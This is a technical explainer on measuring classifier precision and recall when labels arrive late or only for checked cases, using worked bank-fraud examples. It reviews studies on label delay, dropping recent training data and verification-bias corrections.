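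Both methods assume that people keep reporting at the same speed. If the bank introduces an app that makes reporting easier, June might show 120 frauds after one month instead of 80. That could mean 300 frauds reported at the old speed or 200 reported faster, and the bank can't tell which from the one-month count. Comparing June's one-month and two-month counts at the end of August will help, because faster reporting leaves fewer frauds to arrive in the second month.

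The curve also omits positives that nobody ever finds. If each month really contained 250 frauds and customers never noticed 50 of them, the table would look the same and the curve would still reach 100% at four months. True completeness would be 80% at four months and 32% at one month. A flat curve therefore shows only that labels have stopped arriving. To find hidden frauds, the bank would have to investigate a random sample of old payments that it counts as legitimate. With 10,000 payments a month, about 0.5% of the payments counted as legitimate would be hidden frauds, so a sample of 2,000 would contain about ten.

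The bank has stored its predictions, so it can draw separate curves for the frauds the classifier flagged and the frauds it missed. It needs both curves when lateness depends on the score. If the curves coincide, lateness is probably unrelated to whether the classifier flagged the fraud, and the bank can use a single value of c at each age.

### Why subgroups need their own curves

A pooled curve can be correct for all customers together and badly wrong for each group. Suppose 50 of June's 200 frauds are against businesses and 150 are against private customers. After one month, the bank has recorded 70% of the frauds against businesses (35) and 30% of those against private customers (45). Pooled completeness is still 80 / 200, or 40%. Dividing each group's count by 0.40 gives about 88 frauds against businesses instead of 50, and about 113 against private customers instead of 150. The pooled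 curve also moves when the mix of customers changes. If businesses suffered half of all frauds, pooled completeness would be 50% after one month, even though neither group reported frauds any faster.

Separate curves have more sampling error because each is estimated from fewer frauds. For an estimated completeness of 40%, the standard error is two percentage points with 600 old frauds and nine with 30.

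Gosciak, Balagopalan and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, measured delays in the reporting of patients' race, which health authorities need to compare outcomes between groups. They measured these delays by subgroup in the records of 5.3 million adult patients at more than 1,000 American primary care practices. Each update to a record adds a dated entry and keeps the old ones, so the researchers could reconstruct what the data set contained on any past date. They counted the delay from the first date the practice could have reported a patient's race to the date the information reached the data set.

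Over 73% of patients had some delay before their race was recorded, and more than half had a delay of at least 60 days. Race was recorded fastest for groups such as American Indians and Pacific Islanders, and more slowly for White, Black and Asian patients. Patients whose race was recorded late were older, visited more often and had higher rates of all six outcomes studied (three diagnoses and three kinds of test or screening).

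To measure how much this distorted comparisons, the researchers took 1.8 million patients and their outcomes for the first quarter of 2018. They calculated the rate of each outcome by race as it would have appeared at the end of that quarter, when 59% of the patients had a recorded race, and recalculated it at intervals until all of them did. They kept the outcomes fixed, so the rates could change only because more race records had arrived.

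The early rates were too low by 2.15 percentage points on average, because the patients who were still missing were less healthy. The largest error, an underestimate of 5.56 points, was for HbA1c (a blood test for diabetes) among Hispanic patients. Differences between groups were more accurate than the rates, since errors in the same direction partly cancel. For HbA1c, the average error was 4.78 points in a group's rate but 1.34 points in the difference between two groups.

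Local errors were larger than the national averages suggested. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and those of Asian or Pacific Islander origin, but three years later the data for the same quarter showed a gap of more than five points. Within individual practices, 13% of the early estimates were wrong by more than ten points.

Gosciak and colleagues also tried estimating missing race data from patients' names and addresses. This reduced the error in the rates for all six outcomes, but significantly reduced the error in the differences between groups for only three. Like every completeness curve, theirs leaves out labels that never arrive. They excluded the roughly 11% of patients whose race never became available, so the curve reaches 100% by construction.

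They measured rates of illness and testing, not a classifier's performance, but an audit of recall by race would depend on the same late records. If sicker patients are also easier to diagnose, an early audit would probably underestimate recall, and by different amounts for different groups.

### The two-snapshot test

An evaluator can also test a classifier by holding everything fixed except the labels. The evaluator trains it on the labels as they stood on the training date, then scores its predictions against a much later snapshot of the labels.

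For example, a bank might train a classifier on payments up to 31 December 2024, using only the frauds on record that day. The classifier then scores the payments from January to March 2025. The bank waits until 31 December 2025, when even the newest payment is nine months old, and calculates precision and recall from the labels on record by then. The result is a fair estimate of how the classifier would have performed in use, apart from frauds that nobody found.

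Adding a second classifier and a second set of test labels separates the harm done in training from the error in measurement. The second classifier learns from the same old payments with the same features, but with the labels of December 2025. The extra test labels are those on record on 31 March 2025. Suppose the test contains 1,000 frauds, 60% of them on record by that March, and that lateness has nothing to do with the score:

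| | Scored on labels from March 2025 | Scored on labels from December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels from December 2024 | Precision 0.40, recall 0.70 | Precision 0.67, recall 0.70 |
| Trained on labels from December 2025 | Precision 0.38, recall 0.80 | Precision 0.64, recall 0.80 |

The bank isolates the training harm by comparing the two classifiers on the December 2025 labels. Recall is 0.70 instead of 0.80, so late labels in training make the bank miss another tenth of all frauds. It isolates the measurement error by scoring the classifier trained on the December 2024 labels against both sets of test labels. The predictions are identical, so the rise in precision from 0.40 to 0.67 comes entirely from late reports.

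The easiest experiment to run on an old data set produces the result in the bottom right-hand cell, because the file usually contains only the final labels. Even if a researcher splits the file by date and trains on the older part, that part includes labels that arrived after the split date. A bank working in December 2024 therefore could not have obtained the recall of 0.80.

Features and thresholds can leak future information too. If one feature is the number of past frauds at a shop, it must count only the frauds on record when the classifier made its prediction. The bank must also choose its threshold from the labels it had on the training date. Even a careful test evaluates a classifier from a year ago, and the fraudsters may have changed their methods since.

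### What happened when researchers removed hindsight

Two older studies measured how much hindsight in the training labels had inflated published results. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, used 1.1 million programs submitted over two and a half years to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Those products may miss a malicious program when it first appears and recognise it later. The researchers trained a detector on the labels available when each program first appeared, and again on labels collected months later. The later labels raised the measured detection rate by almost 20 percentage points, but a detector in real use could not have had those labels for its newest training data.

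In *The Importance of Accounting for Real-World Labelling When Predicting Software Vulnerabilities*, Jimenez, Rwemalika and colleagues (2019) found an even larger effect. They tested three published methods for predicting which parts of a program contain security flaws, using 1,898 flaws in 74 releases of the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and Wireshark. They scored the methods with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses.

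| Program | Mean score with hindsight labels | Mean score with labels available at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| OpenSSL | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Wireshark | 0.43 | 0.10 |

The methods looked ready for use with hindsight labels and were close to useless without them. One likely reason is that developers had found few of the flaws by the training date, which left the classifiers with very few positives to learn from. (Vulnerability labels also contain errors that have nothing to do with delay.)

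The detectors in both studies are old, and the size of the effect depends on how slowly labels arrive in each field. Late training labels still caused large errors in the mortgage classifiers that Yin and colleagues tested in 2026.

### When predictions wait in a queue

Many classifiers work on a continuous stream of data and learn from each label as it arrives. Researchers usually evaluate them by test-then-train, in which the classifier predicts a case, receives its true label at once, and updates itself before the next case. If the label is late, the evaluator has to hold the prediction and score it when the label arrives. Meanwhile the classifier keeps learning from the labels of earlier cases, so it might make a different prediction if it classified the waiting case again.

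The evaluator must then choose which prediction to score. Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet (2020), in *Performance measures for evolving predictions under delayed labelling classification*, distinguish the initial prediction, made when the case arrives, from the final one, made just before its label does. They build on continuous re-evaluation, a method they introduced in *Delayed labelling evaluation for data streams*. The method divides each case's waiting time into equal parts, 100 in their experiments, and calculates accuracy separately for each part.

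They also combine these accuracies into a weighted average. The weight falls from 1 for the initial prediction to 1/α at the end of the wait, and the user chooses α. With α = 1, every prediction counts equally, which suits a display of bus arrival times that passengers read until the bus comes. A larger α suits bankruptcy forecasts, because a warning the day before is of little use.

Their experiment on electricity prices shows how misleading the final prediction can be. The task was to predict price changes at least 24 hours ahead, and the method with the highest final accuracy only repeated the last label it had received. It succeeded because prices at neighbouring times tend to move together, and the last label was very recent by the end of the wait. A bank that must approve or block a payment immediately can use only the initial prediction.

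The evaluator should also plot results by prediction date. If labels take 30 days to arrive, a chart organised by the date the labels arrived will show a failure that began on 1 March as if it had begun on 31 March.

Evaluation on a data stream often uses only a recent window of cases. When positives are rare, that window may contain no labelled positives, which leaves recall undefined. Prati and de Faria examined a stream of card payments in which 0.17% were fraudulent. If frauds occurred independently, 18% of windows of 1,000 payments would contain none. The actual share was 38%, because frauds come in clusters. If every label arrives 500 payments late, only the older half of each window has labels, so the window is effectively 500 payments long. The expected share with no fraud is then 42%, and the actual share was 59%. The window must therefore exceed the delay by enough cases to include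 some positives.

A single run on a stream is weak evidence about the effect of delay. In one simulation by Prati and de Faria, positives took 60 steps to confirm and negatives took 5. Recall on the labels that had arrived was 0.859, but the true value was 0.711. They attribute the gap to the excess of quickly confirmed negatives, but recall depends only on positives. They repeated a related simulation with similar delays 200 times, and the average error in recall was only −0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.066.

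### How much accuracy delay costs

Late labels also make a continuously learning classifier worse, because it can learn only from older examples. Researchers measure this effect exactly by taking data whose labels they already know, hiding each label from the classifier for a fixed time, and scoring every prediction against the true label.

*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how late labels affect accuracy on four collections of dated photographs. In the largest, the classifier predicted which of 712 regions a photograph was taken in. The photographs arrived in batches of 128. Accuracy was 20.2% with immediate labels and 11.7% when labels came 100 batches late. About half of that loss occurred with a delay of only ten batches, or 1,280 photographs out of 39 million. On landmark photographs, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points at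 ten batches and only 1.5 more at 100. For satellite images, the paper gives inconsistent figures for the loss at the longest delay, from 4.4 to 7.4 points, so only the direction is reliable.

Csaba and colleagues attribute the loss to changes in the data over time, and their collection of American school portraits supports this. A classifier trained to tell male from female students lost accuracy when long hair became common among boys around 1970. Its accuracy recovered quickly with immediate labels and more slowly with late ones. The researchers also mention another explanation, that photographs of the same kind arrive in bursts, so a classifier with immediate labels can do well by favouring whatever label it has just seen. Even a short delay removes that advantage, which may explain some of the loss and why the first ten batches of delay reduce accuracy so much.

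More computing power helped little on the 712 regions when the delay was long. Csaba and colleagues also tried 12 existing methods that learn from the newest photographs before their labels arrive, and none beat simply waiting for the labels on the same computing budget. Their own method retrains on old labelled photographs that resemble the newest unlabelled ones. It recovered 87% to 100% of the loss on landmarks, 16% to 33% on the 712 regions and almost nothing on the school portraits.

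The loss varies just as much outside photography. In *When Does Oversampling Help?*, Awad and Sengar (2026) tested 15 classifiers on six real data sets and delayed labels by up to 1% of the length of the data. They measured performance by the G-mean, the square root of the product of the recalls on the two classes.

| Data set | Effect of delay on initial predictions |
|---|---|
| Forest cover | Several methods lost more than half of their G-mean |
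| Electricity prices | Sharp drop at the shortest delay, little further loss |
| Network attacks | Most methods stayed at about 0.90 or above |
| Card fraud, credit applications, insects | Almost no change |

The number of changes in the data did not predict the loss. An automatic detector found 74 changes in the insect data and 45 in the forest data, but only the forest classifiers performed worse with delayed labels. Awad and Sengar conclude that the loss depends on how far each change moves the boundary between the classes. An evaluator therefore can't infer the loss from the number of detected changes and has to measure it on the data in question.

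Awad and Sengar also asked the classifiers for new predictions while cases waited for their labels. This raised the G-mean by as much as 0.25 on the forest data but changed almost nothing on the credit applications. Oversampling, which gives the classifier extra examples of the rare class, significantly increased that gain in only one of nine comparisons on real data. The gain is partly a result of the design, because the last new prediction comes at most 100 labels before the case's own label, from a classifier with almost no delay. A new prediction helps only if the user can still change the decision.

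Prati and de Faria cite a broader experiment by Parreira and Prati (2026), who found that measured performance fell as latency rose across eleven data sets and seven lengths of delay. The forest and card fraud results show that such an average reveals little about any one application. In the experiments by Csaba and colleagues and by Awad and Sengar, every label arrives after the same delay, so they leave out the harm done when positive labels arrive later than negative ones and the classifier learns from unreported frauds as if they were legitimate payments.

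## Waiting for labels and dropping recent data

The simplest remedy for late labels is to score only cases old enough for their labels to have arrived. This needs no model of the delay, but it leaves fewer cases, and the result describes how the classifier performed some months ago. A developer can also leave the newest cases out of the training data, but the classifier then never learns from recent behaviour.

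### Choosing the observation window

The completeness curve shows how many more labels arrive with each extra month of waiting. Suppose again that a bank's customers report 40% of frauds within one month, 70% within two, 90% within three and all of them within four. There are 200 frauds a month. The classifier flags 250 payments a month, of which 160 are fraudulent, so its true precision is 0.64. On 31 July the bank tests it on the payments from January to June, using a fixed waiting window. It leaves out payments newer than the window and, for the rest, counts only the frauds reported within the window after each payment.

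| Window | Completeness | Flagged payments old enough | Expected measured precision | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40% | 1,500 | 0.256 | 0.011 |
| 2 months | 70% | 1,250 | 0.448 | 0.014 |
| 3 months | 90% | 1,000 | 0.576 | 0.016 |
| 4 months | 100% | 750 | 0.640 | 0.018 |

Waiting four months instead of one halves the data but raises the standard error by only 0.007, and it removes an error of 0.384. Even if the bank flagged only ten payments a month, the typical error would be lower with the four-month window (about 0.088) than with the three-month window (0.101). Losing cases is therefore rarely a good reason to shorten the wait in a test. A better reason is that fraudsters may have changed their methods since March.

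Measured precision equals true precision times the completeness among flagged positives. The evaluator can therefore decide how large a relative error in precision is acceptable and use the shortest window at which the curve for flagged positives has reached 1 minus that error. A bank that accepts an error of 10% can use three months, and one that accepts 5% needs four. If too few positives remain, adding older cases is better than shortening the window. Measured recall is close to true recall when the curves for flagged and missed positives are close together, which may happen before or after either curve flattens.

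*TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from Ant International, a payments company. For payments made in April and May 2026, 65.5% of the fraud reports received by 26 October had arrived within 30 days, 85.7% within 60, 93.9% within 90 and 98.3% within 120. The share passed 95% after 95 days and 99% after 135. If the same delays apply to flagged fraud, an evaluator working on 1 December who accepts a 5% error can use payments made up to 28 August. Reducing the error to 1% moves the cutoff to 19 July, 40 days earlier.

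Those waits are probably a little too short, because the figures leave out any fraud reported after 26 October, when the newest payments were only 148 days old. The April payments, which had a month longer for late reports to arrive, took 148 days to reach 99%, against 124 for the May payments. Chargebacks alone (payments reversed after a dispute) took 119 days for April and 117 for May, so the slowest reports seem to have come from banks.

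The bank must also decide whether to count reports that arrive after the window closes. If it uses everything known on 31 July for all six months of payments, average completeness is 83% and measured precision is 0.533, which is closer to the true value than the result from any window shorter than three months. But this method also creates the false decline described earlier, with measured precision falling from 0.64 for March payments to 0.256 for June payments. If the bank counts only reports from the first two months after each payment, measured precision is 0.448 in every month from January to May. That figure is too low, but a sudden drop in May would mean either that the classifier had got worse or that customers had begun to report more slowly. A short window of equal length for every payment is therefore good for detecting changes, while a long one is good for estimating the classifier's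 precision.

Just-in-time defect prediction classifies each change to a program as clean or as the cause of a bug. Developers treat a change as clean once a fixed waiting time has passed without a bug report. Song and Minku argue in *A Procedure to Continuously Evaluate Predictive Performance* that companies need to track such classifiers continuously to decide whether to trust them, which is a reason to keep the wait short. However, *On the validity of retrospective predictive performance evaluation* warns that labels assigned this way may be wrong, which affects the validity of continuous evaluation.

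### What waiting costs a classifier in training

A longer window improves the training labels and reduces the number of cases that carry them. *Delay Complexity Dimension* puts this trade-off into a formula. Suppose a developer has a fixed time T to collect data and waits W before reading each label. Of the n cases that could have been collected without waiting, n(1 − W/T) are usable. A label read at once is wrong with probability ν₀, and this probability shrinks exponentially with waiting, at a rate β. The paper then bounds the excess error, meaning how much more often the trained classifier errs than the best classifier of its kind:

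excess error ≤ C₁ν₀²e^(−2βW) + C₂d / [n(1 − W/T)]

Here C₁ and C₂ are constants, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of candidate classifiers is. The first term comes from wrong labels and falls as W grows. The second comes from having too few cases and grows without limit as W approaches T. At W = 0 the first term falls at a rate of 2βC₁ν₀² and the second rises at a rate of C₂d/(nT), so some waiting lowers the bound whenever

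2βC₁ν₀² > C₂d/(nT)

Waiting is therefore most useful when many early labels are wrong but are soon corrected, data are plentiful and the classifier is simple. In a simulation built on the same assumptions, excess error fell from 0.068 without waiting to almost zero at W = 6, then rose again at longer waits as fewer cases remained.

The paper describes a moderate window as beating "immediate labels", by which it means the unreliable labels a developer gets by not waiting. True labels available at once would be better still. The simulation is more direct evidence than the proof, because the proof compares upper bounds on the error, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error. The paper's assumptions also leave out two things that matter in practice. They allow labels to be wrong in both directions, whereas late labels turn only positives into negatives, and they treat the data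 as unchanging over time, which makes old cases as useful as new ones.

The paper's test on real data could not show the downside of waiting. It used about 16 million advertising clicks from the company Criteo, with delays of up to 30 days. The labels available after 12 hours held about 45% of the information in the final labels, and those available after 30 days held about 98%. With short waiting windows, a classifier trained on the labels recorded so far had an AUC about 0.02 lower than one trained on the final labels, and the gap closed by 30 days. Performance only improved with waiting, because the dataset already contains every label and a longer window removes no clicks.

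*Mind the Gap* (Sarig, Guy and colleagues, 2025) focuses on changing behaviour, using classifiers at Meta that predict whether a user will fail to pay. The labels take several weeks or even months to arrive, and the signs of future nonpayment can change considerably in the meantime, so a classifier trained only on settled cases is biased towards old behaviour. Sarig and colleagues instead used signals that appear soon after a transaction to generate provisional labels for recent cases. These labels are much fresher than the final ones but noisier, so they reduce bias from outdated data but add variance. They report that this trade-off was favourable in offline and online experiments on several of Meta's systems, with a statistically significant increase in revenue, after allowing for nonpayment, on live traffic.

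This is a reason to be wary of long windows in training, but relying on provisional labels is riskier in testing. A classifier scored on provisional labels gets a higher score for predicting the early signals, whether or not the user eventually pays. The Meta result is convincing partly because it was measured by revenue on live traffic, which does not depend on those labels.

The window is only part of the delay, because financial institutions also check a retrained classifier before they use it. *On the impact of industrial delays when mitigating distribution drifts* (2025) calls this extra time deployment delay. With a 95-day window and 30 days of checks, the newest payment in the training data is 125 days old when the classifier goes into use. The study examined drift detectors, which trigger retraining when the data appear to have changed. In one industrial application, an evaluation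 that ignored the delays overestimated by up to 39.86% how well the detectors limited performance loss.

### Bugs that stay hidden for several releases

Software bugs are hard to cover with any waiting window because they can stay hidden for years. Chen, Nagappan and colleagues studied 20 Apache programs in *An Empirical Study of Dormant Bugs* (2014) and found that, in the median version, 33% of the bugs introduced were found only after the next version was released. Fixing these late bugs changed a median of 19 lines of code, against 10 for other bugs, and their causes were more often rare conditions or control-flow mistakes. A short window would therefore test a classifier mostly on simpler bugs, and correcting for the number of missing labels would not fix that.

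The 19 projects that Ahluwalia and colleagues studied are also Apache programs, with more than 4,000 bugs and 600 releases between them. Falessi and colleagues published a revised version of the study in 2021. The 15 classifiers use features such as a file's length, how many times it was revised and how many people worked on it. To label the files, the researchers needed to know when each bug entered the program. If the project's bug tracker recorded an affected version, they used that. Otherwise they looked up when somebody had last edited the lines that the developers changed to fix the bug. A file counts as faulty in every release from when the bug entered it until the bug was fixed.

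To isolate the harm done in training, the researchers compared the same classifiers trained with and without hindsight (see the opening section). Training without hindsight reduced recall by a median of about 90%. At that loss, a classifier that would have found half of the faulty files with complete labels would find only one in twenty. They report no significant change in precision, but a table in the 2021 version, which uses a paired test, shows a significant fall for three of the 15 classifiers.

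It is harder to say how many labels were missing, because the 2021 version contains an error. For each project, it lists the number of faulty files known in hindsight, the number labelled faulty at the time, and a "loss", defined as the share of faulty files without a label. The project AVRO had 54 faulty files, of which 17 were labelled, so the loss should be 37 / 54, or 69%. The printed figure is 31%, which is 17 / 54. Going by the counts, the printed loss for all 19 projects is the share of faulty files that were already labelled.

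The error may lie in the counts rather than in the loss column. Another table gives the proportion of faulty files in each training set as 0.01 for Falcon and 0 for Chukwa, while the listed counts of labelled files imply 0.34 and 0.37. The small proportions would make sense if the column listed as labelled files instead counts the faulty files that had *no* label. The figures for other projects mostly support this reading, though some don't match exactly. The choice of reading matters little for the typical project, since the median share of faulty files without a label is 54% on one reading and 46% on the other. It can matter much more for a single project, as Chukwa was missing either 98% or 2% of its labels.

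Losing half the labels can reduce recall by much more than half. If only 50% of faulty files have a label, and labels are missing independently of the features, a classifier learns probabilities half as large as the true ones. Even a file that almost certainly contains a bug then scores just below 50%, so a classifier with the common default threshold of 50% flags almost nothing. Some of the 90% loss may therefore come from a threshold that is too high, which a developer could lower without any new labels.

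### When the test labels are incomplete too

The 2020 preprint includes an experiment on measurement error that is not in the 2021 version. Ahluwalia and colleagues trained and tested each classifier with the labels known when the test period ended, then repeated the comparison on the same releases with the labels known at the end of the project. Both the training and the test labels differ between the two runs, so the results combine harm to the classifier with measurement error. However, the test files are newer than the training files and had more labels missing.

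The researchers calculated the relative bias of each result, which is the size of the error divided by the result obtained with hindsight. The median was above 50% for precision, recall and F1, but only 5% for AUC. The AUC figure understates the error, because chance alone gives an AUC of 0.5. For example, an estimate of 0.76 when the AUC with hindsight is 0.80 has a relative bias of 5%, but it leaves out 13% of the classifier's advantage over chance.

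Precision was significantly lower with the incomplete labels for nearly all of the 15 classifiers, usually by a large margin, while recall did not change significantly for any of them. The formulas for late labels predict this pattern when lateness has little to do with the score. Incomplete training labels alone produced the reverse pattern.

Recall can have a median relative bias above 50% and yet show no significant shift, because relative bias measures the size of the error regardless of direction, whereas the significance test tests for a consistent direction. Suppose true recall is 0.40 in two projects, and the incomplete labels give 0.60 in one and 0.20 in the other. The relative bias is 50% in both, but the average error is zero. Measured recall is too high in a project where developers find the flagged bugs first, and too low where they find the missed ones first. Chance adds to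 this variation in small projects. With ten recorded faulty files in the test set, a recall of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.15. Even without a consistent shift across projects, the recall measured in a single project may therefore be badly wrong in either direction.

The incomplete labels also often led to the wrong choice of classifier. Across six measures and 18 projects, selecting with these labels identified the best of the 15 classifiers in 49 of 108 comparisons. Picking at random would succeed about once in 15 tries, so the incomplete labels were much better than chance. But 15 of the 49 successes come from three projects (Connectors, Crunch and TomEE) where the correlation between the measured and true rankings is listed as exactly zero on every measure. Those zeros might mean that many classifiers tied, which would make a "best" one easy to find. Without these projects, the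 count is 34 of 90.

AUC preserved the ranking better than the other measures. The preprint reports a correlation above 0.75 between the two rankings in 19 of the 108 comparisons, but its table contains only 13 such values. Eight of them come from the 18 comparisons that use AUC, and five come from the 90 that use the other five measures. In the Zeppelin project, the two rankings by F1 were almost reversed, with a correlation of −0.83.

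### What dropping recent releases achieved

Developers cannot tell which recent files contain undiscovered bugs, but they can avoid the releases where such files are most common. The researchers removed files labelled clean from the last one to four releases of the training data, kept the files already known to be faulty, and tested on nearly complete labels. Compared with removing nothing, the average changes were as follows.

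| Releases affected | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +17% | +41% | +33% | +3% |
| 2 | −1% | +67% | +37% | +3% |
| 3 | −27% | +45% | +7% | +2% |
| 4 | −39% | +29% | −9% | 0% |

These are relative changes, so a recall of 0.10 would rise to 0.14 after the removal of one release, not to 0.51. Falessi and colleagues recommend removing the clean files of the last release only, since going back further costs precision. (The 2021 version gives the change in F1 for four releases as +9%. The preprint's −9% fits the other measures better, so a minus sign probably got lost.)

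The preprint mostly describes dropping whole releases, while the 2021 version describes dropping only the files labelled clean. The gains are identical apart from that one sign, and an example in the preprint also mentions removing only files labelled clean, so the procedure was probably the same both times and the preprint's main description was imprecise.

The difference matters because removing only negatives takes out wrong labels but also raises the share of positives in the training data. A classifier trained on a larger share of positives gives higher scores and flags more files, which would raise recall even if every removed label had been correct. Falessi and colleagues reply that removing one release made the data only slightly more balanced, and that rebalancing usually raises recall at the expense of precision, whereas here both improved. They therefore attribute the improvement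 to the cleaner labels.

The reply is somewhat convincing for one release and much less so for three or four. Even for one release, the proportion of faulty files typically rose by about 30%, for example from 0.09 to 0.12 in Crunch. That rise is small in absolute terms but not obviously small compared with a 41% gain in recall. After four releases the proportion in Crunch had reached 0.76, and precision fell sharply, as one would expect from a classifier trained on far too many positives. The tiny gain in AUC also suggests that the classifiers flagged more files without getting much better at ranking faulty files above the rest.

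One-sided removal may also mislead the classifier. Once the clean files of the last release are removed, every remaining file from that release is faulty. The features include the age of the release, so the classifier could learn that new files are faulty and then flag too many of the files it is supposed to judge. The study lacks a control that removes the same number of clean files at random from all releases. If recall rose just as much with that control, cleaner labels would explain little of the improvement.

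The statistical tests do not settle the matter either, because they appear to fit one straight-line trend across zero to four releases. The significant result for precision could therefore come from the steep losses at three and four releases rather than the gain at one. The effect on AUC was not significant. The numbers reported with the tests also imply 12 projects, not 19. According to the text of the 2021 version, performance improved significantly on every measure except recall, but in its table the exception is AUC.

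The time between releases also varies widely between projects. Connectors put out 118 releases in 3,311 days, about one every four weeks, while Whirr put out eight in 1,788 days, about one every seven months. In earlier research cited by Falessi and colleagues, bugs took about a year to fix on average. Leaving out one release would therefore remove most of the unreliable labels in some projects and very few in others. A developer would do better to choose the cut-off in days, using the project's own completeness curve.

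No one seems to have independently replicated the Apache study. In 2018, McIntosh and Kamei found an apparently opposite result, that classifiers of code changes did better when trained on the latest three months than on a longer history. Falessi and colleagues mention this result and suggest that both findings could be right if the best training data are neither very old nor very new. That is plausible, but the two studies involved different prediction tasks and different projects, and neither directly tested training data of intermediate age.

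For comparing classifiers rather than training them, Ahluwalia and colleagues advise accepting a result about a few old releases over a wrong result about all of them. They estimate that an evaluator must ignore over 74% of a project's releases to bring the share of affected labels down to 5% or less, which would leave about nine of the 36 releases of a project like Storm. Unlike in the training experiment, the evaluator must drop every file from the excluded releases, including those already known to be faulty, for the same reason that the bank had to drop the recorded frauds among its newer payments.

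## Correcting scores when someone decides which cases are checked

Waiting for labels helps only if they will eventually arrive. When a doctor, a lender or the classifier's output determines which cases get checked, the rest may never be labelled, and the labels for old cases are then no more complete than those for new ones.

Selective checking causes an error that medical statisticians call verification bias. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. Machine learning researchers call the same problem selective labels, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases that defendant, so an algorithm meant to improve on judges has to be tested using outcomes only for defendants whom judges released.

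### Weighting the checked cases

Suppose the bank's classifier looks for a kind of fraud that customers don't notice, so that the bank learns the truth about a payment only by investigating it. As before, 1,000 of the 10,000 payments are fraudulent and the classifier flags 1,250. Investigators check every flagged payment and a random 10% of the rest. On average they find:

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Not checked | Total |
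|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 450 | 0 | 1,250 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 7,875 | 8,750 |

Among the checked payments, recall is 800 / 820, or 0.976, and the false positive rate is 450 / 1,305, or 0.345. The true values are 0.80 and 0.05. Both measures are too high because the checked payments include everything the classifier flagged but only a tenth of what it didn't.

To correct the scores, the evaluator counts each checked payment ten times if the classifier did not flag it. The 20 frauds among these payments then count as 200 and the 855 legitimate payments as 8,550, so recall is 800 / 1,000 and the false positive rate is 450 / 9,000. For AUC, the evaluator weights each pair of a fraud and a legitimate payment by the product of their weights.

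Begg and Greenes's formula does the same thing. Let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, and let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of positives among the checked cases in each group. Then

recall = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀)

false positive rate = n₁(1 − p₁) / [n₁(1 − p₁) + n₀(1 − p₀)]

Precision is simply p₁, so it needs no correction as long as the checked flagged cases are typical of all flagged cases.

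*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) applies the formula to a scan for coronary artery disease. All 2,688 patients had the scan, but only 471 had angiography, an invasive test that settles the diagnosis.

| | Disease | No disease | Never checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| Normal scan | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

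Doctors checked 30% of the patients with abnormal scans and 3.5% of those with normal ones. The correction lowers recall from 0.975 to 0.819 and the false positive rate from 0.856 to 0.408, while precision stays at 0.457. The corrected recall is much less certain than you would expect from the number of patients, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.68 to 0.93, because it depends on the five patients who had the disease despite a normal scan.

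The formula also assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, doctors chose whom to check without regard to anything else that signals disease. Arifin and Yusof tried another method that lets the chance of angiography depend on the disease itself, which gave a recall of 0.712 and a precision of 0.655. Those figures imply that 74% of the unchecked patients with abnormal scans had the disease, compared with 46% of the checked ones. That would be surprising if doctors tended to send the sicker patients for angiography, so the second method isn't necessarily closer to the truth, and which assumption is right can't be determined from the labels.

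### How many random checks are enough

If the bank checks no unflagged payments, no weighting can recover recall. The bank knows of 800 frauds among the flagged payments, but any number of the 8,750 unflagged payments could also be fraudulent. Recall could therefore be anything from 0.08 to 1, while measured recall and the measured false positive rate would both be 100%. Prati and de Faria make the same point about cases that a system leaves unlabelled unless they are audited. If none are audited, nobody can validate a correction for those cases.

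A small random sample makes recall estimable. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, study exactly this design for algorithms that find diseases in medical records. Reviewers read the charts of every patient the algorithm flags and of m randomly chosen patients among the N it does not flag. If a share p of those m patients turn out to have the disease, the estimated number of missed cases is Np, with a standard error of

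N × √[(1 − m/N) × p(1 − p) / (m − 1)]

The factor 1 − m/N shrinks the uncertainty as the sample approaches the whole group. To get the standard error of recall, one multiplies by TP / (TP + FN)², where FN is the estimated number of missed cases. Applied to the bank, their planning version of the formula gives:

| Random checks of unflagged payments | Missed frauds found, on average | Standard error of recall | Approximate 95% interval |
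|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 0.104 | 0.53 to 0.93 |
| 200 | 4.6 | 0.073 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
| 500 | 11.4 | 0.045 | 0.70 to 0.87 |
| 875 | 20 | 0.034 | 0.73 to 0.86 |
| 2,000 | 45.7 | 0.021 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

The precision of the recall estimate depends mainly on how many missed frauds the checks uncover. If they uncover k, and the sample is a small part of the group, the standard error of recall is roughly R(1 − R) / √k, where R is recall. Two hundred checks are enough to show that the 0.976 is wrong, but not to tell a recall of 0.75 from one of 0.85.

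With only 100 checks, there is about a 10% chance of finding no missed fraud. The formulas above would then give a recall of 1 with a standard error of zero, wrongly implying that recall is known exactly. Tang and colleagues instead find the largest number of missed cases that would still leave at least a 2.5% chance of finding none. For the bank, that number is 315, so the evaluator can conclude only that recall is probably between 0.72 and 1.

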